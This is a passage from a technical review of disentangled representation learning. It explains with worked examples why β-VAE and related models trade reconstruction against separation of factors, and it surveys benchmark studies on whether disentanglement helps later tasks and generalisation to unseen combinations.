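In this example, raising β does not improve disentanglement. Each of the three signals already has its own dimension at β = 1, and *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* derives separated codes for every β, as long as the learning rate is small. Raising β from 1 to 4 only loses a signal. The benefit people saw on real images must therefore come from something the linear case leaves out, or from a part of the VAE that is present at any β.

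### Why the dimensions line up with factors

VAEs favour particular axes partly because programmers, for convenience, gave the encoder a diagonal posterior, which means it outputs a separate noise level for each dimension and no correlations between them. In principle, the VAE's objective should not favour any set of axes, since rotating all the codes leaves the prior unchanged and the decoder can undo the rotation. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) showed that the diagonal posterior breaks this symmetry.

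In the linear example with β = 1, the dimension for the strongest signal, which has variance 4, needs a noise variance of 0.025, while the dimension for the second strongest can have 0.1. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, each dimension contains both signals. Noise in either dimension then disturbs the strongest signal, so both need a fairly low noise variance of 0.04. The added precision raises the total loss by about 0.22 nats per example. If the two signals had equal variances, the rotation would not change the loss.

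Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version for non-linear decoders. They fixed the total precision and assumed that every dimension is either precise or switched off, which held for more than 90% of training time in their experiments. Under these conditions, the noise does the least damage when small changes in different dimensions alter the picture in directions at right angles to each other, as principal components do.

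One experiment gave a β-VAE an encoder that could also output correlated noise. On dSprites, using a variant of the mutual information gap, the normal β-VAE scored 0.33 and the modified one 0.12, which was hardly better than a plain autoencoder (0.09) and worse than a plain VAE (0.21). These scores varied a lot between runs, but the decoder's distance from right angles showed the same pattern. It was 0.76 for the normal β-VAE and 1.73 for the modified one, compared with 1.86 for a random decoder. Limiting information was evidently not enough on its own to produce disentanglement.

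A higher β does help somewhat on non-linear data. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* compares two models trained on pictures of a single blurry dot. With β = 1, the model spread the dot's two coordinates over four dimensions, and in places a tiny change in the code made the dot jump. With β = 150, it used two dimensions and the dot moved smoothly. The paper's explanation is that a high β forces the bell curves that encode different pictures to overlap, so the decoder sometimes reconstructs a neighbouring picture instead of the right one. The resulting error is smallest when neighbouring codes belong to similar pictures.

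Neither mechanism identifies the true factors directly. Directions at right angles in pixel space match the true factors only if those factors happen to change the image at right angles to each other. The linear analysis also doesn't explain why models trained on dSprites usually separate horizontal from vertical position. Both contribute equally to the images, so the analysis gives no reason to prefer them to two diagonals. The explanation may be that the range of positions is square, and a square looks different after a 45-degree turn.

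### What disappears first

The same 2018 study measured the order in which factors enter a code. The researchers gave a decoder the true dSprites factors, each with an adjustable amount of noise, and slowly raised the total divergence allowed from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model used all the allowed divergence to encode horizontal and vertical position. Size began to enter at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the correct shape at 15.4 nats and the correct rotation only at 23.8 nats.

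Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels away from its true place makes most of its pixels wrong, while rotating it slightly leaves most of them right. The reconstruction term adds up errors over pixels and does not depend on what a later task will need.

Suppose a robot's camera sees a wall that fills 4,000 pixels and a warning lamp that fills one. The wall's brightness drifts by about 3% of the full range, which gives a variance of 0.001 per pixel, or 4 over the whole wall. The lamp is on in half of the pictures, which gives a variance of 0.25. These match the strongest and weakest signals in the linear example, where the loss depends only on variance, so at β = 4 the code records a barely visible change in the wall and omits the lamp. Rarer events have even lower variance. If the lamp is on in only one picture in twenty, its variance is 0.0475, and even a plain VAE with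 the same noise setting omits it.

Differences in how much objects contribute to the reconstruction error can also help to separate them. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) describes scenes with two balls that move independently. The larger ball contributes more to the error, so the model tends to encode it first and adds the smaller one when the capacity allows. The β-VAE separated the two positions in most cases. If the capacity stays low, however, the same difference in size may cause the model to leave out the smaller ball.

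A disentanglement score may not reveal that a model has lost a factor. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trained a β-VAE that stored position and size but ignored rotation, and it still scored 100% on the original β-VAE measure (they left shape out of the test). The classifier in that measure has to identify which factor was held fixed, and it could identify rotation by elimination because none of the stored factors was fixed.

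### Penalising only the useful part

Most improvements on β-VAE try to penalise only some of the three quantities that make up the divergence term. The divergence is the average of log q(z|x) − log p(z). To split it, Chen and colleagues added and subtracted log q(z), where q(z) again covers the whole data set, and the logarithm of the product of the single-dimension distributions q(zⱼ), then regrouped the terms:

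average divergence = I(x; z) + TC + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

The three parts are the information about the picture, the total correlation, and each single dimension's distance from the prior.

In the linear example, the dimensions are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data set, so the last two parts are zero. All 3.45 nats are information, so a higher β can only remove information. By contrast, extra weight on the total correlation alone, however large, would leave the solution unchanged, with an error of 0.3.

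FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) and β-TCVAE both add this extra weight, but they estimate the total correlation differently. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles the values of each dimension separately, which destroys any dependence between dimensions. It then trains a second network to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and the network's success indicates how dependent the dimensions are. β-TCVAE estimates the total correlation directly from a batch, without a second network.

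On dSprites, Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE reached a mean score of about 0.82 on their own disentanglement measure, compared with 0.73 for the best β-VAE, at the same reconstruction error of around 45. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered scenes, the best scores were similar and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower (3,515 compared with 3,570). Both models learned position and size on dSprites but had trouble with rotation and shape.

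Chen and colleagues found much the same with the mutual information gap. As they raised the weight, β-VAE lost too much information, while β-TCVAE modelled the data better and scored higher. On images of chairs, β-TCVAE also captured the material and the rotation of the legs on swivel chairs, two subtle properties that β-VAE missed. But about half of β-TCVAE's runs still scored rather poorly. Removing the penalty on information made no significant difference.

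*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* replaces the β-weighted penalty with γ·|KL − C|, where γ is large (1,000 in the experiments) and the target capacity C rises slowly during training. On dSprites, C went from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 steps. The model should then encode the factors one at a time, each in its own dimension, until it has enough capacity for all the detail. On a coloured version of dSprites, the model separated position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no score. Locatello and colleagues later included the method, as AnnealedVAE, in their large comparison, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

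The target C applies to the whole divergence, which includes both the information a code carries about the image and the mismatch with the prior. dSprites has 737,280 images, so a code can carry at most ln 737,280 ≈ 13.5 nats of information about which one the encoder received. Rotation appeared only at 23.8 nats, so at least 10 of those nats must have been mismatch with the prior.

*β-Annealed Variational Autoencoder for glitches* (2021) gets a similar effect by lowering β from a high value to 1, which removes the need to choose C. In the linear example, the model would start encoding the three signals as β fell below 40, 10 and 2.5 respectively, and the final error would be 0.3. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that schedules set by hand are hard to control and can harm disentanglement on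 some data sets.

Research on the total correlation penalty continues. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) splits total correlation into even smaller terms. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) still treats total correlation as the term that produces disentanglement. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines β, C and the total correlation penalty in a single loss, with β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases.

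### Quantised codes and diffusion decoders

Another way to limit information is to allow each dimension only a fixed set of values. In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), each dimension picks one entry from a learned list, and FactorVAE's penalty encourages the dimensions to be independent. The length of the list limits the information, so the model does not have to blur every stored value to save nats. In principle, five dimensions with 40 possible entries each could identify every dSprites image exactly. According to the survey of text models by Zhang and colleagues, quantised codes are easier to interpret than continuous ones, but harder to combine and optimise.

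Most of the newer work changes the decoder. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps, optionally guided by a code. *Denoising Multi-β VAE* (Uppal, Takida and colleagues, 2025) first trains one VAE for a range of β values. At the lowest β it is a plain autoencoder, and at the highest its code contains no information. A diffusion model then learns to convert a high-β code step by step into a low-β one, which the decoder turns into a sharp picture. A user can change someone's apparent age in the disentangled code and still get a clear image. The paper reports disentanglement comparable to that of specialised methods and image quality comparable to that of leading generators.

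However, a sharp picture can still be inaccurate. The diffusion model receives only the high-β code, so it has to fill in whatever that code has lost. If the code omits the warning lamp, the picture may show a sharp lamp that is wrongly on or off. The method therefore eases the trade-off for people who edit or generate images, but an agent that acts on the disentangled code gains nothing from the added detail.

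Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the trade-off in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*. They trained a small diffusion autoencoder on 3D Shapes 25 times, changing only the random seed. The runs ended with similar reconstruction quality but very different disentanglement. They split early into two groups. After 576,000 of the 3 million training images, one group already reconstructed almost as well as it ever would, but its codes were much less disentangled. The other group improved more gradually in both reconstruction and disentanglement, and ended with more disentangled codes.

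Rasal and colleagues suspected that the first group was bypassing the code. A diffusion decoder also receives the noisy picture, and skip connections between its early and late layers let it copy details from it. Removing these connections improved disentanglement but made reconstruction substantially worse. They therefore kept the connections but added gates that start almost closed, and began training with a narrower range of noise levels.

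The baseline had a mean DCI disentanglement score of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over ten seeds. Giving the noise levels different weights in the loss raised this to 0.93 ± 0.08, and the most consistent variant scored 0.93 ± 0.04. The gates and the schedule seem to have made the scores more consistent across seeds without raising the average further. The loss only rewards removing noise and includes no penalty on total correlation.

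### Where the trade-off comes from

These results suggest that the trade-off comes mostly from the β-VAE family of objectives rather than from disentanglement itself. The trade-off isn't logically necessary, since the separated and mixed codes of the grid world contain the same information. β-VAE limits the information in its code to get separation, and this blurs the reconstructions. FactorVAE got more separation at the same reconstruction error, and Rasal and colleagues got very different amounts of separation at similar quality using a single objective.

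Results from models that were not trained to reconstruct images support the same conclusion. Łazęcka and Szczurek applied their linear transformations to the codes of pretrained models such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The transformations are invertible, so they lose no information. However, the method needs labels for the variables and can only rearrange what the pretrained code already contains.

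A code trained without reconstruction can still lose important information, as the weaker results of Equivariance by Contrast on shape and size showed. Every objective gives some details more weight than others. The β-VAE objective favours details that change many pixels, and a contrastive objective favours details that help distinguish its training examples.

Requiring independent dimensions when the factors are correlated can still limit how well a model fits the data, as it did in earlier experiments cited by Łazęcka and Szczurek. But disentanglement does not require this independence. The trade-off is harder to avoid when training without labels, because something else has to favour one arrangement of the code over the others. Whatever does so may worsen reconstruction, as happened when Rasal and colleagues removed the shortcuts.

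## Large benchmark studies: does disentanglement help later tasks?

By 2019 researchers had several methods for learning disentangled codes without labels, but little evidence about which worked best or whether the codes made later learning easier. Locatello and colleagues studied both questions in the same 2019 paper as their impossibility theorem. They tested six methods, which were β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalises covariance between the dimensions of the code. They trained each method on seven data sets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and other chance events in training), for a total of 12,600 models.

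*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the extended version from 2020, added the robot-arm images of MPI3D and a seventh score, and covered 14,400 models in total. All had the same architecture and ten code dimensions, and were trained for 300,000 steps.

### Method, settings and chance

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. The extended version repeats the 37% and 59%, but these figures fit the original data sets and scores. The averages in its own, larger table are 43% and 64%. The seed's share varied a lot. For the D score, it was 10% on SmallNORB, a set of images of toys, and 58% on dSprites with a noisy background.

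A model trained with a poor setting and a lucky random seed often beat one trained with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Good models were also hard to identify without labels, because reconstruction error, total correlation and other quantities available during training did not reliably predict disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues stressed in their 2020 commentary that reusing the best setting from one data set on another did at least as well as a random choice in only 59% of trials. The figure was 81% when the data set stayed the same and only the seed changed.

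Good settings did carry over from dSprites to its coloured version. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), the paper that introduced MPI3D, similarly found that the choice of model and settings transferred from simulated to real images, although the trained models transferred poorly. Settings may therefore transfer only between data sets that show much the same scenes. Rasal and colleagues found in 2026 that diffusion autoencoders, which are newer models, are also sensitive to the seed.

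Most of the penalties apply to codes sampled with the encoder's noise, but later tasks usually receive the mean code, without noise. The study also found that stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the mean codes. The one clear exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises covariance between the means directly. Noise can hide dependence between dimensions. For example, suppose two dimensions have identical means with a variance of 0.1, and each adds its own noise with a variance of 0.9. The means have a correlation of 1, but the samples have a correlation of only 0.1.

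### How far the scores agreed

On dSprites and two of its variants, all the original scores except Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score correlated strongly with one another. On the other data sets, the correlations were mild. The pairs that agreed best were the β-VAE score with the similar FactorVAE score, and the mutual information gap with D. The seventh score, the interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues, agreed poorly with the rest.

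The second pair is surprising, because the gap mainly measures compactness and D measures modularity. Part of the explanation seems to be that most of the models either gave each factor one dimension, which raises both scores, or spread several factors over several dimensions, which lowers both. Codes with only one of the two properties were less common.

Even so, the scores could rank two models in opposite orders. *A Sober Look* describes two models trained on 3D Shapes that looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one dimension at a time. One had a gap of 0.66 and a D of 0.77, and the other had a gap of 0.33 and a D of 0.94. Rankings also changed when the researchers kept a score's formula but estimated the links between dimensions and factors differently, for example with mutual information in place of boosted trees. They recommend the D formula, ideally with both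 estimates. (A line in the paper's conclusion reads as if the scores all measured the same thing, but a "not" seems to be missing, since the main text argues the opposite.)

### Reading off single factors

The study used the simplest possible later task, predicting each factor's value from the code. The predicting model, or readout, was either logistic regression (a linear classifier) or boosted trees, trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled examples. Most disentanglement scores correlated with accuracy on the dSprites variants and to some degree on 3D Shapes, but weakly or not at all on other datasets, such as a set of car images.

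Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled codes needed less data by dividing accuracy with 100 examples by accuracy with 10,000. This ratio did not reliably rise with disentanglement. The main exception was 3D Shapes with boosted trees, where the more disentangled codes also had higher accuracy with 100 examples.

The ratio is a rather poor measure of how useful a code is. A code that gives 30% accuracy with 100 examples and 33% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.91, while one that gives 70% and 95% has a ratio of 0.74. The first code looks more efficient only because it has lost information that extra data cannot recover. In the study, some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios on dSprites with a complicated background because their accuracy was low throughout.

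Locatello and colleagues caution that their models did not reliably produce disentangled codes. Supervised models might have given a different result. The finding is therefore good evidence against expecting the unsupervised methods of 2019 to reduce the data needed for later tasks, but much weaker evidence about disentanglement itself.

The positive correlations with accuracy are also ambiguous, because a disentanglement score can partly measure informativeness. If a code has lost an object's shape, no readout can predict shape from it, and shape adds nothing to the mutual information gap. Accuracy and the score then both fall because information is missing, not because of how the code arranges the remaining factors.

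### A reasoning task

A task that requires comparing several factors gave a more favourable result. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Locatello, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Between one and three factors stay constant along each row. The solver has to work out from the two complete rows which factors these are, then choose from six candidates the picture that keeps them constant in the third.

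The researchers trained 360 encoders on single pictures from modified versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes. They then trained ten reasoning networks on each encoder's codes, 3,600 in all. A reasoning network applies the same small network to every pair of pictures, adds up the results and scores each candidate. Average accuracy reached about 80% on dSprites and 90% on 3D Shapes, compared with 17% for guessing.

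For the first 20,000 training steps, the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy, and D slightly less so. By 100,000 steps, no disentanglement score correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error predicted it better. The arrangement of the code seems to affect how quickly a network learns, while the information in the code seems to limit how well it can eventually do. The mutual information gap was a weak predictor even early on, which suggests that compactness mattered less than modularity.

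Each training step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles. The benefit therefore lasted far beyond what most people would call a small data set, although the paper calls this early phase the "few-sample regime". This total also shows how much training these networks needed.

The task probably explains much of the difference from the earlier result. To check whether two pictures share a colour, a network with the code (x, y, c) only has to compare the third numbers. With the mixed code (x + y, y + c, x + c), it must combine all three numbers to recover each colour, and learn a similar rule for every other factor. When the task is to predict a single numerical factor, a linear readout can learn the rule for that factor directly from the labels, whereas in the puzzles the only feedback is which candidate was right.

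Information was less of a confounder here because most encoders reconstructed their pictures well. In their 2020 paper on training with pairs of pictures, Locatello and colleagues repeated the experiment on 3D Shapes and again found a benefit only with little data. However, they ranked the encoders by reconstruction loss. In models trained on pairs, a low loss often accompanies disentanglement, but it also indicates a more informative code, so the benefit in this second experiment could come from either.

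### From simulated to real robot images

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a readout still works when the images change. The images show a three-jointed robot finger next to a cube. Seven factors vary: the three joint angles and the cube's position in two directions, rotation and colour. The data set has one million simulated images and 1,809 photographs of the real device. The factors are not fully independent, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor.

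The researchers trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs that differed in one factor. The architecture from the 2019 study never captured all seven factors, so they built a much larger one. Only the models trained on pairs learned highly disentangled codes, and 29% of them had a D above 0.99.

Readouts then learned to predict every factor except colour from 10,000 labelled images, and the researchers tested them on images of a different kind:

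| Test images | Had the encoder trained on such images? | Link between disentanglement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cube colours new to the readout | Yes | Strong for boosted trees, mild for neural networks |
| Cube colours new to the encoder as well | No | Weaker, but noticeable for boosted trees |
| Photographs of the real robot | No | Minor at best |

A small example shows why separation can help in the first test. Suppose a readout learns the cube's position p only from red cubes, whose colour value c is 0. With the code (p + c, p − c), both numbers equal p during training. A readout that uses only the first number makes no mistakes on red cubes, but is wrong by 3 on a cube with c = 3. Averaging the two numbers would cancel the colour, but a readout can fit the training data without doing so. With the code (p, c), a decision tree has to use p, because c never varies during training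 and a tree cannot split on a constant.

Neural networks had less to gain from disentanglement because they can separate mixed factors themselves. In the study by Dittadi and colleagues, they seemed to transfer better only when disentanglement was very high.

Separating the factors cannot correct an encoder's errors on unfamiliar images. Adding noise to the encoder's training images was simpler and helped more with real photographs. It significantly improved transfer in the tests with images new to the encoder and made no difference in the others. With an encoder trained this way, readouts trained only on simulated images located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range in each direction.

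The highly disentangled models were also the ones trained on pairs, so the correlation across all 1,080 models is partly a comparison between two kinds of training data. Among the models trained on pairs, the more disentangled ones also had lower reconstruction error, so some of their advantage may have come from keeping more information about the input.

### When two factors move together

Real data often contain stronger correlations than the one that arises because a finger cannot enter a cube. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height. One can imagine changing either alone, but a system trained on photographs of people may well store both as a single "size". The researchers used the six methods from the 2019 study to train 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and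 MPI3D in which two factors were positively correlated, at several strengths.

The methods failed to separate the correlated factors. On one version of 3D Shapes with a strong correlation between object size and viewing angle, even the model with the highest D among 180 models mixed the two factors across two dimensions. One dimension followed the main trend, in which size and angle rise together, and the other captured smaller deviations from it.

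The training objective rewards this. Suppose size s and angle a follow bell curves with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then (s + a)/√2 and (s − a)/√2 are independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so after rescaling they match the VAE's prior exactly. If s and a each had their own dimension, a decoder given independent values would draw large objects at small angles far too often.

Träuble and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, reversible codes. If the factors are dependent and the prior is independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled. This is worse than the situation in the impossibility theorem, where entangled and disentangled models fit equally well.

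Two methods fixed the problem with a little supervision. The first corrects a trained model using a small number of labelled examples. A few are enough, probably because the model has kept both factors and undoing a linear mixture of two dimensions requires only a few coefficients. The second trains the model on pairs of images that share some factors, since a pair in which only the size changes shows that size and angle can vary separately. Such pairs may be impossible to get when the factor is a person's sex or race, which matters because one proposed use of these codes is to keep such attributes out of decisions.

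Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, proposed a remedy that needs no labels. It replaces independence with the milder requirement that every combination of values can occur. For each pair of dimensions, the method lists all combinations of the values in a training batch, finds the combination farthest from its nearest actual code, and penalises that distance. If a batch contains only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the combination (0, 1) is missing and the penalty is 1. If all four combinations are present, the penalty is zero, even if two of them are rare.

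This penalises the solution the older methods found. If size and angle each run from 0 to 1, their sum runs from 0 to 2 and their difference from −1 to 1. But the sum is 2 only when both are 1, and their difference is then 0, so a sum of 2 never occurs with a difference of 1. The code (size, angle) has no such gaps as long as the data include some large objects at small angles.

In experiments with more than 20,000 models, Roth and colleagues' method raised D by up to 61% relative to older methods (for example, from 0.40 to 0.64). It also improved accuracy by up to 28% on classification tasks where the proportions of the factors had changed since training. Typical gains were smaller. The method still relies on the autoencoder's built-in biases to find the right factors, because some entangled codes also meet the requirement.

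### Sequences and real recordings

The 2025 benchmark by Barami and colleagues shows how well newer methods separate factors in data that change over time. It compares six methods on six data sets using up to ten measures. The best method, their own, describes each sequence by simple linear dynamics and reserves one part of the code for whatever stays constant. Its average score, where 1 is perfect, depended heavily on the data:

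| Data | Best method's average score |
|---|---|
| Videos of cartoon characters | 0.95 |
| Videos made from 3D Shapes | 0.96 |
| Two video versions of dSprites | 0.83 and 0.71 |
| Synthesised melodies | 0.55 |
| Real air-quality measurements | 0.42 |

A plain VAE did equally well on the air-quality data. The averages include measures of explicitness and stability over time, so they may overstate how well the methods separate the factors. The other five methods averaged 0.26 or less on modularity alone.

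The researchers also trained their best model on real videos of people talking. The reconstructions were blurry, and when they swapped the part of the code for a person's sex between two videos, the background also changed. Real videos are also hard to score. The vision-language model used for labelling agreed with human labels on sex in all 100 samples, but on shirt colour in only 63%.

This benchmark measures disentanglement but does not test whether disentanglement helps with later tasks. If current methods cannot yet separate the factors of real videos, comparing their models would provide little evidence about how useful that separation is.

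### What a correlation across models can show

Most of the evidence on later tasks comes from training many models, scoring each one for disentanglement, and checking whether the higher-scoring models do better. This can show that a score is useful for choosing among models like those in the study, but it cannot by itself show that disentanglement caused the better results, because method, penalty strength and seed can change what information a code contains as well as how that information is arranged.

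Many of these studies also report rank correlations, which ignore the size of an effect. If ten models have accuracies from 90.0% to 90.9%, in the same order as their disentanglement scores, the rank correlation is 1, even though the best and worst differ by less than one percentage point. A correlation among poorly disentangled models may also fail to show a benefit that appears only at very high scores. In the robot study, neural networks seemed to benefit only at such scores.

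A more direct test is to take one code, mix its dimensions in a way that can be undone, and train the same readout on both versions. Both contain the same information, so any difference in performance must come from how it is arranged. Eastwood and colleagues came close to this test when they linearly mixed the MPI3D factors, which hampered random forests but not neural networks. Their task was only to recover the factors, so the result does not show whether a network would learn the reasoning puzzles as fast from a mixed code as from an unmixed one.

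## Tests on unseen combinations of familiar factors

Most of the encoders in the later-task studies were trained on every combination of factors. A test of whether separation helps with unseen combinations has to leave some out of training. Combinations matter because their number grows much faster than the number of factor values. In the grid world, ten columns, ten rows and ten hues make 30 factor values but 1,000 combinations, and a fourth factor with ten values would raise the number of combinations to 10,000.

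In the most favourable case, very few examples are enough. Suppose that a code, or anything else a system has to learn about each state, is the sum of one term per factor:

f(x, y, c) = a(x) + b(y) + d(c).

One can then start from the state (0, 0, 0) and add the 27 states that differ from it in a single factor. These 28 examples determine the other 972 states, because

f(x, y, c) = f(x, 0, 0) + f(0, y, 0) + f(0, 0, c) − 2·f(0, 0, 0).

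For example, suppose the starting state has the value 5. Changing only the column to 3 gives 8, changing only the row to 2 gives 6, and changing only the colour to 7 gives 1. The state (3, 2, 7) must then have the value 8 + 6 + 1 − 10 = 5.

The formula fails if the factors interact. If f is the product of x and y, all 28 examples have the value 0, and the formula wrongly predicts 0 everywhere. Pictures are closer to this second case, because the effect of an object's shape on a pixel depends on where the object is.

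### Squares that never appear on the right

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed parts of dSprites and 3D Shapes, trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on the rest, and tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing pictures. They compared three kinds of gap:

| Gap in the training data | Example from dSprites | Result |
|---|---|---|
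| A small range of every factor at once | Ellipses in the bottom right corner, at certain sizes and rotations | All models succeeded |
| Every picture that joins two particular values | Squares in the right half | All models failed |
| Part of one factor's range | Any shape in the right half | All models failed |

The first gap covers only one of the 243 cells formed by dividing each of the five factors into three ranges, and the training data still include very similar ellipses at slightly different positions, sizes and rotations. A model can fill this gap by interpolating between training images, whether or not its code is disentangled. The second gap removes a sixth of the data, but training still includes squares on the left and other shapes on the right. In the third, positions on the right never occur in training, so it does not test combinations of familiar factors.

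How disentangled a model's code was did not affect how well it generalised, only the kind of errors it made. When squares at a particular position were left out of training, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew whichever shape they had seen there that looked most like a square.

In the most informative test, the decoder received the true factor values instead of an encoder's output. It had a lower reconstruction loss than the complete models, but it still drew the wrong shape. Learning a better representation could not have fixed this, since the decoder already had a perfect one. Deeper decoders did not help either.

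The researchers also considered whether plain reconstruction does too little to make a decoder combine factors. In a second task, the model received two pictures and an instruction, such as "shape", and had to redraw the first picture with the shape from the second. The resulting codes were highly disentangled, with a D of 0.96 for the small gap and 0.71 for the missing pair. The loss on unseen pictures was low for the small gap (14, compared with 37 in training) but high for the missing pair (346, compared with 50 in training).

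### When the encoder fails as well

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the encoder half of the autoencoder. They trained models on the redrawing task until most were highly disentangled on the training pictures, then looked at the codes for unseen pictures. The encoder misplaced many of these codes, usually shifting them towards combinations it had seen. An encoder trained directly on the true factor values made the same kind of mistake.

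The symmetry definition of disentanglement requires f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every state, including states missing from the training data. An encoder that misplaces squares on the right does not meet that definition, however well it scores on the training pictures. Such failures show that disentanglement may not extend to new combinations. The experiment with a perfect code shows that, even if it did, it would not have been enough for the model to generalise to them.

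The models handled some unseen combinations, such as new pairs of floor colour and wall colour in 3D Shapes, and of object shape and background colour in MPI3D. The two factors in each pair affect different pixels, so a model can learn each from its own region without having to combine them. Shape and position, however, jointly determine the same pixels, and Montero and colleagues call such factors interactive. Whether the tested factors were interactive explains much of the earlier disagreement between studies.

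They also tried models designed for related problems. One stored discrete factors such as shape in separate discrete dimensions, and it failed on the missing squares. Another, which built group transformations into its representation, succeeded on floor and wall colours but failed when the factors interacted. A decoder designed to treat position explicitly succeeded when the data contained only circles but failed once the shape could be a square or a triangle.

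*Lost in Latent Space* tested models that treat the whole picture as one scene. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) withheld similar combinations when training Slot Attention, a model that represents each object in a separate part of its code. In one test, the training data showed pill-shaped objects in only half of the colours. After training on a new data set, the model could even reconstruct shapes it had never seen.

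### One number or a vector per factor

Drawing a picture is harder than reading off its factors, so a model may draw unseen combinations badly even when its representation captures them well. In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) therefore trained encoders on a random tenth of the combinations, fitted a linear readout to 500 labelled pictures from that tenth, and tested the readout on the other nine tenths.

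Stronger pressure towards disentanglement made the results worse. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a penalty weight of zero was best in most cases, and models with higher disentanglement scores did not generalise better. Layers just before or after the code often worked better than the code itself. The most consistent results came from an autoencoder that describes each picture in a sequence of up to ten discrete symbols, when the readout used the decoder's processed version of that sequence.

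But a higher β also removes information, so these results do not isolate the effect of separation. In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) replied that the problem was using a single number per factor. They repeated the test with four models, once with one number per factor and once with a vector. SAE relies on the structure of its decoder to separate factors, and VCT is based on a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. R² is the share of the variance in numerical factors that the readout explains.

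| Model on 3D Shapes | R², number → vector | Accuracy, number → vector | DCI score, number → vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.96 | 0.44 → 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.45 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.98 | 0.65 → 0.31 |
| SAE | 0.72 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.63 |
| VCT | 0.56 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.86 → 0.85 |

Using vectors instead of single numbers improved generalisation in every model, even though the disentanglement score fell sharply in two cases. Copying each learned number several times to form a vector changed nothing, so the benefit must come from what the extra dimensions store. Plain autoencoders also generalised better with wider codes. This suggests that much of the gain came from keeping more information, whether or not the code was disentangled.

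Yang and colleagues also ran a version of the direct test that the correlational studies lacked. They started with the true factor values, which gave an R² of 1.00 and a disentanglement score of 0.99, and mixed them with a random invertible matrix. The score fell to 0.18 but R² stayed at 0.99, as expected with a linear readout. In another test, they kept the factors separate but rescaled and shifted the code differently for training and test images. The disentanglement score stayed at 0.99, while R² fell to 0.46. To generalise, this readout needed the code to represent factor values the same way in new combinations as in old ones, which the disentanglement score did not measure.

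### A spot of light

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied why a decoder fails even with a perfect code. They used 28-by-28 images, each showing one blurry spot of light at column x and row y. The decoder received x and y as separate inputs, so no encoder could introduce errors. The training images left out every spot inside a central square, so they covered every column and every row but lacked many of their combinations.

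The researchers tried several ways of encoding the coordinates. In one, two units became more active as x and y increased. In another, each coordinate had 28 units, and those nearest to its value were the most active. The decoder failed with every version. Given a position inside the square, it drew several spots, some in the requested column and others in the requested row.

The spots came from the training pictures. The decoder was overlaying memorised pictures that matched one of the two coordinates. To check this, Liang and colleagues compared the overlap between its output pictures with a simple rule. Let κx be 1 if two pictures have the same x and 0 otherwise, and define κy in the same way. The rule for their similarity is

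κx + κy − κx·κy,

which is 1 if either coordinate matches. The measured overlaps followed this pattern closely. Drawing the spot correctly requires both coordinates to match, which is the product κx·κy alone.

They then measured what happened to the two coordinates inside the decoder. Let u be the change in a layer's activity after a small step in x, and v the change after a small step in y. Their factorisation score is

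1 − |u·v| / (|u|² + |v|²).

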